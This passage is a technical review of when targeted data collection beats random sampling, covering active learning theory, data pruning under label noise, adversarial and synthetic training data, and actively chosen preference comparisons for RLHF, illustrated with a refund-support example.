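The gain keeps growing as ε shrinks if there is no noise, but it settles near 10 with 10% noise. Once ε is much smaller than ν, the two formulas reduce to ν/ε² and ν²/ε², whose ratio is 1/ν. The excess error then falls as 1/√n under both strategies, and the learning curves differ only by a constant factor. Mussmann and Liang's formula for logistic regression also levels off, at 2.5 to 5 for a 10% limiting error. The formulas here leave out constants, so they can't distinguish a limit of 10 from a limit of 5.

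The gain can grow over a wide range of excess error ε before it levels off. At 1% noise, it is about 3 when ε is 0.1, 26 when ε is 0.01 and 100 when ε is 0.001, and then it stops growing. An experiment that ended at 1% excess error would show the gain growing steeply but not the ceiling.

A lower bound on the number of labels needed doesn't guarantee that any algorithm gets close to it. Earlier general guarantees for active learning included an extra factor that could cancel the saving, such as a measure of how widely the nearly best rules disagree with one another. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removed that factor from the main term. For every class of rules, the best active algorithm's main term is smaller than random sampling's by a factor of order 1/ν. On noisy tasks, targeting can therefore achieve a gain of this order in principle, which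 is also the most it can achieve on the hardest data.

### Exceptions to the simple formula

The term log₂(1/ε) is right only for rules that binary search can find. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) use the star number to measure how hard a class of rules is to search. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a base rule and, for each input in the set, another rule that differs from the base rule on that input and no other in the set. Problems like Dasgupta's circle, where a small exception could be almost anywhere, have a large star number.

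For a single cut-off, the star number is 2. For a band of refund amounts that managers review, it is unlimited, because the band could be narrow enough to include only one request. If the band must cover at least a tenth of the scale, the star number is between 20 and 22, and if it must cover at least a thousandth, it is between 2,000 and 2,002. Hanneke and Yang's bounds replace the logarithm with roughly the smaller of the star number and 1/ε. With perfect labels and a band of any width, targeting needs about 1/ε labels, the same as random sampling.

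In this case, a little noise increases targeting's advantage over random sampling. At 1% noise and an ε of 0.0001, random sampling needs about 1,010,000 labels to find the best band, about 50 times as many as the roughly 20,000 that targeting needs. Because of noise, the learner must collect many labels for similar requests, and targeting can skip that repetition wherever the answer is already clear.

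The gain also keeps growing if ambiguous requests are rare. Suppose the chance of approval falls smoothly as the amount rises and passes 50% at the cut-off. Staff then split almost evenly only on requests very close to the cut-off, and the share of requests within a given distance of an even split halves when that distance halves. For this pattern, Hanneke and Yang give about 1/ε^1.5 labels for random sampling and 1/ε for targeting. The gain is therefore about 1/√ε, which is 10 at an excess error of 0.01 and 100 at 0.0001. The gain doesn't keep growing for the ten unrelated types because a fixed fifth of all requests stays close to a coin flip. The gain can therefore grow on one task but not on another, even if both have 10% noise.

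These results are about yes/no rules, and the guarantees are loose at practical sizes. Hanneke and Yang's upper limits include factors that can be as large as the fourth power of a logarithm, which is more than 2,000 when ε is 0.001. Hanneke and Yang also assume an endless supply of unlabelled inputs and expect their algorithms to use a very large number of them.

Measured savings are much smaller than 1/ν. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested an algorithm that requests each label with a probability that depends on how much the remaining plausible rules disagree. To correct for the skewed sample, it gives more weight to examples it was unlikely to request. On five standard datasets, it requested between 40% and 82% of the labels, a gain of 1.2 to 2.5, and its error was within one percentage point of that from full labelling on four of them. It saved 18% and 32% of labels on the two datasets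 with the highest error rates (29% and 26%), and 56% on the one with the lowest (9%). This fits the theory that savings shrink as error rises, though a fourth dataset with 13% error saved only 25%. The algorithm always labelled the first tenth of the data and at least a tenth of the rest, so its gain could not have exceeded about 5.

The TikTok hate speech study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found almost no gain from targeted selection. All four selection strategies scored within 0.04 of random sampling on the area under the learning curve, and none was reliably better. Choosing the comments with the most uncertain predictions usually did best, but by small margins. Label noise is a plausible reason, since people often disagree about what counts as hate speech, but the study did not test it separately.

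### Small and large budgets

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that a learner gains most from typical examples when the labeling budget is small and from examples it is uncertain about when the budget is large.

Their explanation divides the inputs into an easy region and a hard one, which the model learns separately. Suppose 80% of the support company's questions are about deliveries and 20% are about customs forms, and an answer about customs teaches the assistant only a tenth as much as one about deliveries. With *m₁* batches of answers about deliveries and *m₂* about customs, the error in their worked example is

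0.8 × e^(−*m₁*) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1 × *m₂*).

At the start, another batch about deliveries reduces error 40 times as fast as one about customs, because most customers ask about deliveries and the assistant learns the subject quickly. But the benefit also shrinks quickly. If the company samples at random, the two kinds of batch reduce error equally fast after about 4.7 batches, and after 10 batches another customs batch reduces it about 60 times as fast as another deliveries batch. Hacohen and colleagues prove that such a switch occurs whenever error falls faster than any power law, under some technical conditions. A direct calculation gives the same switch for a power law such as (1 + *m*)^(−*b*).

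Even with this switch, the gain can level off. If the company always divided its budget in the best way, its gain over random sampling in this example would be 2.4 at 10 batches and 3.5 at 20, and would level off at about 4.5. Random sampling already puts a fifth of its labels in customs, so moving nearly all of them there can give at most a fivefold gain. If error in each region followed a power law, the gain would also settle at a constant, because dividing the labels differently changes the error's constant factor but not its exponent.

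To find typical examples without any labels, Hacohen and colleagues use a method called TypiClust:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled images so that it represents similar images by similar lists of numbers.
2. Divide the images into as many clusters as there will be labels.
3. From each of the largest clusters that has no label yet, choose the most typical image, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

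With 10 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and a training method that also learns from the unlabelled ones, TypiClust reached 93.2% accuracy, a 39.4% improvement over 10 images chosen at random. Part of that improvement must come from covering more of the categories, because 10 random images miss three or four of the ten on average, and a model can hardly learn to name a category it has no label for. But TypiClust also beat random samples with equal numbers from each category by a large margin. It did worse when it chose a random image from each cluster, or when it chose the most typical images without clustering.

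To test whether uncertainty sampling fails at small budgets only because a barely trained model estimates its uncertainty poorly, the researchers trained a separate network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its much more reliable estimates to choose the uncertain images. With a few dozen labels, these images trained a worse model than those chosen by ordinary uncertainty sampling. The ordinary scores may have been so unreliable that the selection was effectively random, which is the better strategy at that stage.

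With large budgets, TypiClust falls behind other methods. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reverses TypiClust's last step by choosing the least typical images, and on CIFAR-10 this beat random sampling once the budget was large. Hacohen and colleagues could not say in advance at what budget the better strategy changes, and they warn that on a complicated task a "small" budget may still be a large number of examples. The 2023 study proposes SelectAL, which compares a small-budget strategy and a large-budget strategy with random sampling to find out which suits the current budget.

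All of these experiments used images. A pretrained language model already knows much of the easy region before fine-tuning, so it might reach the switch after very few labels, or start beyond it. The evidence on this is mixed. With a few hundred examples, the translation models of Flores and colleagues learned most from fairly easy sentences, but the summarization models of Ioannou and colleagues gained from difficult documents. Comparisons at these sizes are also unstable. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which studies how to divide a budget between demonstrations and reinforcement learning, excludes budgets under 5,000 from its main analysis partly because the ranking of the options fluctuates at that scale.

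### An imperfect judge of imperfect labels

The third condition is the quality of the selector. Sorscher and colleagues showed that an imperfect selector caps the gain even when every label is right. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, by Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, extends this kind of analysis to training data with wrong labels.

Suppose the support company has a language model sort 200,000 old refund requests into "approve" and "ask a manager", and a second model decides which of these to train on. The theory represents each of them by a set of weights, as in the perceptron:

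- The truth labels each input correctly.
- The labeller, which the paper calls the generator, produces the training labels. Its weights are at some angle to the truth, so it makes the same mistakes every time.
- The judge, or pruning oracle, decides which examples to keep. Its weights may also be at an angle to the truth. It can filter by difficulty, keeping examples either close to its own boundary (hard) or far from it (easy). It can also filter by correctness, discarding any example whose label it disagrees with.
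- The student is a linear classifier trained on what remains. It never sees the judge's weights.

Dohmatob and colleagues derive an exact formula for the student's error when both the number of examples and the number of dimensions are very large. In 15 simulated settings with 200 dimensions, the formula was off by 1.8% on average and by less than 5% in every setting.

They prove that, when data is plentiful and the judge is excellent, the student should train on the hardest examples if the labeller is also excellent, and on the easiest if the labeller is poor.

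In one worked case, the labeller is wrong on 10% of inputs, the judge is perfect and data is unlimited. The labeller's mistakes lie close to the true boundary, so about 35% of the hardest fifth of examples have wrong labels, and almost none of the easiest fifth do. A student trained on all the examples copies the labeller and is wrong 10% of the time. The error rate is 9.6% for a student trained on only the hardest fifth and less than 0.01% for one trained on only the easiest fifth.

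Unfiltered data from this labeller can't bring the student below 10% error, however much the company collects, so for any stricter target the data-efficiency gain from filtering is infinite. This depends on the judge being independent of the labeller. If the company used the same model for both jobs, the student would learn the labeller's rule again, whichever examples the company kept.

Filtering does less well when the judge always keeps hard examples. Dohmatob and colleagues compared that strategy with random selection, using small and large datasets and strong and weak labellers. In three of the four combinations, the student did best when trained on all the data. Keeping a small, hard subset beat the full set only when data was abundant and the labeller was strong.

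They tested the theory on real images from ImageNet, with one pretrained model as both labeller and judge. Besides the switch from easy to hard images described earlier, they found that a model retrained repeatedly on all of its own labels got worse, while one retrained only on hard examples that passed the filter stayed stable. These experiments are not a close test of the theorem, which assumes an excellent judge and a poor labeller.

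Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to interpret published results on AIME, a mathematics competition, rather than running new experiments on language models. In those results, fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples beat fine-tuning on 59,000 on average, but far more data helped on the hardest questions. Dohmatob and colleagues propose that the untuned model is a strong labeller for most questions and a weak one for the hardest.

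This interpretation is consistent with the broad pattern but has some problems. The untuned model scored only 16.5% on the whole competition, which makes it hard to call a strong labeller for most of it. According to the paper, a larger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, usually writes the solutions in such datasets, so the untuned model is not the labeller. Scores on the hardest questions also did not rise steadily with dataset size, since one dataset of 10,000 examples gave 52.1% and another of 114,000 gave 47.9%. Testing the theory would require measuring the quality of the labels and of the judge before training, and then predicting which subset wins.

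### Conditions and predicted gains

A company can measure some of these conditions cheaply. If several people label the same few hundred random questions, their answers show how often staff disagree and whether they split almost evenly when they do. Comparing a sample of the judge's decisions with an expert's shows how reliable the judge is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. The table gives the predicted gain over random sampling in each case.

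| Condition | Gain as the company buys more labels | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are right, or wrong only through random slips, and the rule is simple, like one cut-off | Grows without limit | Proof |
| Labels are right, but the rule may have small exceptions anywhere | Stays near 1 | Proof |
| People split evenly only on inputs very close to the boundary | Keeps growing, but more slowly | Proof |
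| A fixed share of inputs is close to a coin flip | Rises, then levels off at around 1/ν | Proof |
| The budget is too small to teach the common cases | Below 1 for uncertain examples, above 1 for typical ones | Image experiments |
| The budget is large, with easy and hard topics in fixed proportions | Rises, then levels off | Simplified model |
| The selector has a fixed error rate | Levels off, at about 4 for a selector that is 94% accurate | Perceptron theory and image experiments |
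| The difficulty score depends on noisy labels, and the company keeps a small fraction of a large pool | Falls below 1 | Proof and simulation |
| The labeller repeats its mistakes, and an excellent, independent judge filters by difficulty | Infinite for targets below the labeller's own error | Linear theory |
| The labeller repeats its mistakes, and the judge shares them | Neither strategy gets below the labeller's error | Linear theory |

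## Do examples written against the model's errors overtake ordinary ones?

The conditions above apply to choosing among existing inputs. In adversarial data collection, people instead write new inputs aimed at the model's mistakes, which they can search for even when a random sample contains few. But people working for a bonus may write questions no customer would ask.

### How a round works

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the full procedure:

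1. A worker reads a short passage and writes a statement that either follows from it or does not. Deciding which is a standard test of language understanding called natural language inference.
2. The worker sees the current model's answer straight away, and writes ten statements about the same passage to get a feel for where the model fails.
3. Each statement that fools the model earns a bonus, but only if it survives the next step.
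4. At least three other workers label the statement without seeing the writer's label. If they all agree, the researchers keep it. If not, two more workers label it, and the researchers keep it only if four of the five agree.
5. In the dynamic version, the researchers then fine-tune the model on everything collected so far.

In the static version, the model never changes, so writers can keep exploiting the same weakness.

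### A randomized comparison on question answering

Kaushik and colleagues collected questions in a single round, without updating the models, and randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that would fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

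The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For each passage, the first set included whichever of the five questions written against BERT had fooled it. The second included the same number of questions drawn at random from all those the BERT group had written about the passage, and the third included the same number of ordinary questions. They fine-tuned several models ten times on each set.

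The table gives results for RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. The workers had not been trying to fool RoBERTa. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged here over three adversarial tests from an earlier project and over 12 outside datasets, which include news, trivia and biomedical questions.

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
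| 11,300 ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| 11,300 from the adversarial group, successful or not | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| 11,300 that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| 23,100 existing questions plus the ordinary set | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| 23,100 existing questions plus the adversarial group's set | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| 23,100 existing questions plus those that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Training on adversarial questions raised scores by eight or nine points on adversarial tests but lowered them on the outside datasets. Training on ordinary questions beat training on the successful adversarial ones on 11 of the 12 outside datasets. The exception was DROP, whose questions were also written to be hard for a model.

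Training only on the questions that fooled BERT gave much worse results on outside data than training on a random sample of the adversarial group's attempts, probably because the questions that fooled BERT covered a narrower range. In matched sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the adversarial group's and 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers asked about them less often. Some workers turned to arithmetic, including one who asked for the number one digit less than the largest number in the passage.

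Kaushik and colleagues compared adversarial and ordinary data at one dataset size, with about three questions per passage, so their results cannot show whether adversarial data would have caught up at larger sizes.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

To answer that question, Wallace and colleagues narrowed the task to ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday, because running adversarial collection for years on a broad task would cost too much. On the smaller task, a model could improve quickly enough for them to see the effect of many rounds.

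They compared three arms: ordinary writing with no model present, writing against a static model, and writing against a dynamic one. Each arm collected 11,000 examples over 20 rounds of 550. After checking, 7,684 ordinary examples, 7,102 static ones and 6,911 dynamic ones remained. All three arms began with the same RoBERTa model, already trained on large public inference datasets.

The test was separate from all three arms. Three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs, without a model to write against. The researchers dropped 21 on which crowd workers did badly, and people scored 93.2% on the rest.

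For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the dynamic model was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary one, which puts the ordinary model's accuracy at about 79%. The static model finished between them, and all three pairwise differences were statistically significant.

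The dynamic examples were more complex, averaging 12.1 words against 10.1 for ordinary ones, and repeated one another less. A model that saw only the statement, without the passage, could guess the label of 69.7% of the dynamic examples, against 75.4% of the ordinary ones. People writing without a model present tend to develop habits, such as using certain words in false statements, and a model can learn those habits instead of the task.

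Dynamic data costs about twice as much per example, but Wallace and colleagues still consider it the better purchase, because performance with ordinary data had flattened and more of it would have added little. At small budgets, where dynamic data already does worse, the higher price widens the gap. Four rounds of dynamic data cost as much as eight rounds of ordinary data, so dynamic data takes longer to overtake ordinary data when the two are compared at equal cost than at equal numbers of examples.

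The advantage was smaller on a newer model. ALBERT, fine-tuned on the final datasets, reached 83.1% accuracy with ordinary data, 84.6% with static adversarial data and 85.8% with dynamic data. It made 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. Some of the weaknesses the example writers found were evidently specific to RoBERTa.

On two public inference tests, which used outside data, the three final models scored about the same as one another and as the model they all started from. This agrees with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that adversarial data does not make a model better in general. The support company could expect adversarial data to help with a fixed set of refund policies that staff write questions about, but perhaps not with next year's policies.

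### A growing advantage or a single crossover

The data-efficiency gain over ordinary data rose from below 1 to above 1 over the range that Wallace and colleagues measured. Whether it would keep growing is much less clear, for three reasons.

The curve for ordinary examples had levelled off, and the researchers stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off too. The gain may therefore have risen only because the ordinary curve had stopped falling. The results fit two curves that cross once and then run parallel about as well as they fit curves that keep separating.

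Ten passages are also very few. By the time of the crossover, workers had written about 220 statements per passage in each arm, and by the end the model had roughly 700 training examples per passage. An ordinary writer may run out of new things to say about a paragraph. If the crossover always came at 220 examples per passage, a task with 1,000 passages would need 220,000 examples to reach it. It would probably come sooner, because a model can apply some of what it learns from one passage to others, but nobody has run the larger experiment. Kaushik and colleagues' three questions per passage would then be far short of the crossover, which could explain why the two studies differ.

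The baseline matters most for a company like the one in the running example. In both studies, the ordinary data came from crowd workers, who invented similar examples. A random sample of 200,000 real customer questions does not have that weakness. It might also have overtaken the ordinary crowd-written data, but neither study tested this.

### Examples written by a stronger model

The models in these studies date from 2018 to 2020, and current ones are much harder to fool with handwritten examples. Researchers now usually have a strong "teacher" model write questions and answers for a weaker "student" model, and they target the data by choosing the material the teacher works from.

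*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) argues for targeting because a model that generates its own training data freely produces too many examples of skills it already has, so each batch teaches it less. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads text in images, distinguishes two remedies. Coverage-driven synthesis adds more of whatever is underrepresented, and failure-driven synthesis adds variants of examples the model got wrong.

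In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) use sparse training data as a proxy for the student model's errors. They map the student's past training examples using its internal representations and look for sparse regions, where they found that the student was less accurate (a correlation of 0.81). They blend two examples from opposite sides of such a region and have the teacher model write a new mathematics problem in between. In the control, the teacher gets one randomly chosen example at a time.

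They compared the two methods at 500, 1,000 and 4,500 synthetic examples, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The table shows the targeted method's lead in percentage points.

| Student and test | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 4,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3, GSM8K | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Granite 3.1, GSM8K | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 26.6 | 16.7 | 2.3 |
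| Granite 3, MATH | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Granite 3.1, MATH | 6.2 | −3.6 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that the lead shrinks as the dataset grows, which they attribute to the method filling the emptiest regions first. The average lead falls from 7.4 points to 2.2, but most of that fall comes from Mistral on GSM8K, where training on 500 random examples did not change the score. Without that result, the average lead goes from 3.5 points to 1.4 and then back up to 2.1, with no clear trend.

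Targeting looks far better when the same results are compared by the amount of data needed. In four of the six rows, 500 targeted examples beat 4,500 random ones, a more than ninefold gain in data efficiency, though largely because adding random examples barely improved results in those rows. Part of the lead may also come from how the examples were generated, since blending two examples should produce more varied problems than imitating one, wherever the examples come from.

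*Learning from Generalization Patterns* (Song, Razdan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PaDA-Agent, a system that targets errors directly. It tests the student model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a validation set, groups the failures by apparent cause, and writes a strategy for each group. A larger model then generates new examples from the training data according to those strategies, and also from the student's mistakes on the training data. The paper compares PaDA-Agent with AugGPT, which generates examples without looking at errors, and with a method that uses only errors on the training data. Every method added half as many synthetic examples as there were real ones. The scores below are averages over the four tests run at every size.

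| Real training examples | No synthetic data | Untargeted | Aimed at training errors | PaDA-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| 600 | 39.5 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.4 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 49.9 |

PaDA-Agent's lead over plain fine-tuning grows with the size of the training set, from 4.8 points to 8.6. Its lead over untargeted synthetic data shrinks from 5.9 points to 3.4, then rises slightly to 3.7. The lead of the method that used only training errors fell from 3.8 points to 0.6. Most of the apparent growth therefore comes from adding more synthetic data of any kind. PaDA-Agent also needs labelled validation examples to find failures. The researchers set aside 500 for most tasks, which is more than the whole training set in the smallest setting, and a company could have trained on those examples instead.

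Generating training data from a student model's errors does not always work well. Kessler and colleagues, whose uncertainty-based method needed modestly less data than random generation, also had the teacher write variations on questions the student had answered incorrectly. This worked as well as the uncertainty-based method on competition mathematics and an arithmetic puzzle, and on a logic dataset it was at least as good as the best method for some sizes. On GSM8K, however, it did much worse than random generation, and mixing equal numbers of right and wrong answers did not fix this.

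One possible reason is that a student good at school mathematics fails few problems, some of which have faulty reference answers or odd wording, so the teacher produces many variations on a small, unusual set. A variation may also be easier or harder than the original. Kessler and colleagues found that batches built from hard questions were harder on average, but the difficulty of any one question only weakly predicted the difficulty of its variation.

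Variety probably limits how far this kind of data can scale. Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, tested such data on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. From a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, they took 607 that LLaVA got wrong and GPT-4o got right. GPT-4o diagnosed each mistake and wrote new questions to address it. Adding 9,009 of these to LLaVA's training data raised its score from 57.0 to 61.3, while adding the same number of real questions from the benchmark lowered it to 54.3. Increasing the synthetic questions to 124,922 raised the score only to 61.5. On a benchmark of infographics, the score kept rising, from 30.8 with about 10,000 synthetic questions to 34.3 with 86,000, though training on 10,000 real questions gave a score of 31.6, slightly better than the same number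 of synthetic ones.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) raises the same concern for reward models. Its method generates adversarial answers, which a reward model scores wrongly. Training on some of these made the reward model more robust than adding randomly sampled answers did, but training on too many could lead to overfitting, probably because the adversarial answers resemble one another.

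### Hard problems pay off late

In reinforcement learning, ordinary examples stop helping as the model learns to solve them reliably. A common method has the model attempt a problem with a checkable answer several times, then compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts, a problem the model solves half the time gives a mix of right and wrong attempts 99% of the time. That falls to 57% for a problem it solves 90% of the time, and to 8% for one it solves 99% of the time.

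*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on this. They train a model briefly and record the problems whose success rate never reaches 50% and is falling. They extract the mathematical concepts behind those problems and have a stronger model combine the concepts into new problems. They keep only the new problems that the model being trained solves at a moderate rate, typically 25% to 75% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with 40,000 such problems added averaged 56.7 on mathematics tests, compared with 46.7 for a model trained for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. This comparison does not separate the effect of targeting from the effect of having new problems at all.

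A second experiment does include an untargeted control. Liang and colleagues chose 40,000 existing problems that resembled the model's failures and compared them with 40,000 chosen at random from the same collection. The model trained on the targeted problems did better. The random problems soon became so easy to solve that training on them brought no further improvement. The researchers tested only one dataset size, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage would grow with more problems.

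They also compared 40,000 easy, medium and hard synthetic problems over 200 training steps. The easy problems gave the best test scores at first but then stopped helping, while the hardest took longer to help and kept improving the model for longest. The three sets were the same size, and which one gave the best scores depended on how long training ran.

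## Do well-chosen preference questions change the learning curve?

The largest claims for targeted collection, including the projected 1,000-fold gain, come from research on choosing which two replies a person should compare. Choosing the pair takes some computing but no staff time.

### What one comparison can teach

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model's prediction of which of two replies a person will choose depends only on the difference between the replies' scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a difference of 1, the higher-scoring reply has a 73% chance, and with a difference of 3, it has a 95% chance.

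Each label then corrects the scores in proportion to how unexpected it was. If the model gave the chosen reply a 95% chance, training pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.05. If it gave that reply a 5% chance, the force is 0.95. Comparing a good reply with an obviously broken one therefore usually teaches the model very little. By the *p*(1 − *p*) measure that Mussmann and Liang used, a label on a pair with a score difference of 7 carries about 270 times less information than one on an even pair. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* shows that this problem makes the amount of data needed grow exponentially with the range of the rewards for all earlier algorithms that collect preferences during training, whether or not they target their questions.

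The useful pairs to label are those whose outcome the reward model can't predict yet but could learn to predict. A predicted chance near 50% isn't enough to identify them, because two replies with the same content will split people evenly however many labels the company buys. To find useful pairs, researchers train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random starting weights, and select pairs on which the models' predictions differ. The models disagree on unfamiliar kinds of pairs. On a pair that people split over, their predictions converge on 50% after enough similar labels, so the selection rule stops choosing it.

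### A tenfold saving with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported the first large saving from this idea. They trained only a reward model and left the language model, Google's small Gemini Nano, unchanged. Nano wrote 100 candidate replies to each question, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated person chose between them. The researchers compared four rules:

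- **Passive:** take two of Nano's replies at random.
- **Boltzmann:** favor replies with high scores from a single reward model.
- **Infomax:** take the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across an ensemble of 10 reward models.
- **Double Thompson sampling:** draw one ensemble member at random and take the reply it scores highest, then draw another member and do the same, until the two replies differ.

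Each reward model picked the best of 100 new replies to each of 2,048 held-out questions, and was scored by how often the simulated person preferred its pick to an ordinary reply from Nano. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 passive labels with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann, the best rule without an ensemble, was well behind. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, probably because it kept requesting labels for replies that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

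A random pair includes one of the five best replies out of 100 only about 10% of the time. Labels on random pairs therefore provide little information about the differences between very good replies, and the test depends on those differences. This resembles the problem of rare mistakes, and is a reason to expect the gain from choosing pairs to grow as the reward model improves.

Dwaracherla and colleagues thought their plots showed the saving growing with the number of labels, though they called the plots inconclusive. They suggested that it might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. But every learning curve in the experiment levelled off, including the one for double Thompson sampling. They attributed this to the reward model's small size. It was a two-layer network on top of a frozen copy of Nano. The training procedure may also have contributed. Each update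 used only the latest 3,200 choices, so by the time the passive learner had 30,000 labels, it was training on only about a tenth of them.

The simulated person was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on real human choices, which it predicted correctly about 75% of the time. When given the same question twice, it chose the same answer only about 62% of the time, roughly what you would expect if people split three to one on a typical pair. Its answers were therefore very noisy, and under some kinds of noise the gain from targeting eventually levels off. The simulated choices also followed exactly the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward models assume, while real choices may not.

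### Four ways to collect 200,000 choices

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari and colleagues trained the language model as well. They started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had already learned from demonstrations. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and simulated a person's choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored each trained model by its win rate, the average probability that the simulated person would prefer its reply to the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts.

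*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a preference dataset collected in advance, from online RLHF, which collects more preferences during training. Asghari and colleagues compared one offline method with three that collect as they go:

1. **Offline:** the starting model writes two replies to every prompt. The researchers collect all the choices, fit a reward model, and then train the language model with it.
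2. **Periodic:** they do the same in rounds of 25,600 choices. In each round the latest language model writes the replies, and they retrain both models on all the choices so far.
3. **Online:** they update both models after every 64 choices. The current language model writes 16 replies to each prompt, and the simulated person compares two of them picked at random.
4. **Information-directed exploration:** this works like the online method, but an ensemble picks the two replies.

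The ensemble has 100 small networks, called heads, which share one large language model. Each head adds to a common score the output of a random network that never changes and the output of a network that learns from the choices. The heads give similar predictions on familiar kinds of reply, where the learned part can compensate for the random part, and more varied predictions on unfamiliar ones. The extra networks add well under 5% to the reward model's size.

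Sixteen replies form 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that a person would choose the first reply, and the algorithm asks about the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If all 100 heads predict 50%, the variance is zero because they agree that a person is equally likely to choose either reply. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

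The language model then learns from the reward model's predictions. If a reply has an 80% predicted chance of beating its partner, it gets a training signal of 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5), which makes it more likely, and its partner gets −0.3, which makes it less likely. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while under this kind of training and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal.

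Information-directed exploration produced the measured tenfold gain over offline RLHF, with fewer than 20,000 choices against 200,000.

### Where the 1,000-fold projection comes from

To go further, the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to the win rates of both methods:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)

Here *n* is the number of choices, *a* is the number at which the trained model is even with the starting model, and *b* is the exponent. The loss rate, which is 1 minus the win rate, is a power law in *n*, so the gain grows in proportion to n_targeted^(*k* − 1), where *k* = b_targeted / b_offline. In the two headline figures, the gain rises 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000, as the number of targeted choices rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million. So 50^(*k* − 1) = 100, and *k* is about 2.2. The projection therefore requires the loss rate to fall with an exponent 2.2 times as large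 under targeting as under offline RLHF. Each doubling of the targeted choices would then match a 4.5-fold increase in offline choices.

The result depends heavily on *k*. The table starts every case from the measured gain of 10 at 20,000 choices.

| Ratio of exponents, *k* | Gain at 200,000 targeted choices | Gain at 1 million | Offline choices needed to match 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 million |
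| 1.5 | 32 | 71 | 71 million |
| 2.2 (the projection) | 150 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 320 | 3,500 | 3.5 billion |

The experiment could not directly measure a gain much above 10, because the offline data stops at 200,000 choices. Every larger figure relies on extrapolating the offline curve, which has to be extended 5,000-fold to reach 1 billion choices. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the work, accepts the efficiency gain measured in the simulator but is cautious about the projection, because it comes from fitted curves and a single simulator.

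The fitted formula also has no ceiling, so with enough data the trained model's reply would always win. But if the starting model already answers 10% of the prompts as well as any model could, those comparisons are ties and the win rate can't exceed 95%, while the fitted curve continues towards 100%. If the targeted model reached its ceiling before 1 million choices, further labels would not raise its win rate. If the offline model levelled off first at a lower win rate, the true ratio would be infinite. Offline RLHF may well have its own ceiling, because people judge only replies written by the starting model, and these become less like the replies of the model in training.

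The levelling-off that Dwaracherla and colleagues saw makes a ceiling more plausible. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also supports this. It trained language models on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely moved. Larger models also gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter language model and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

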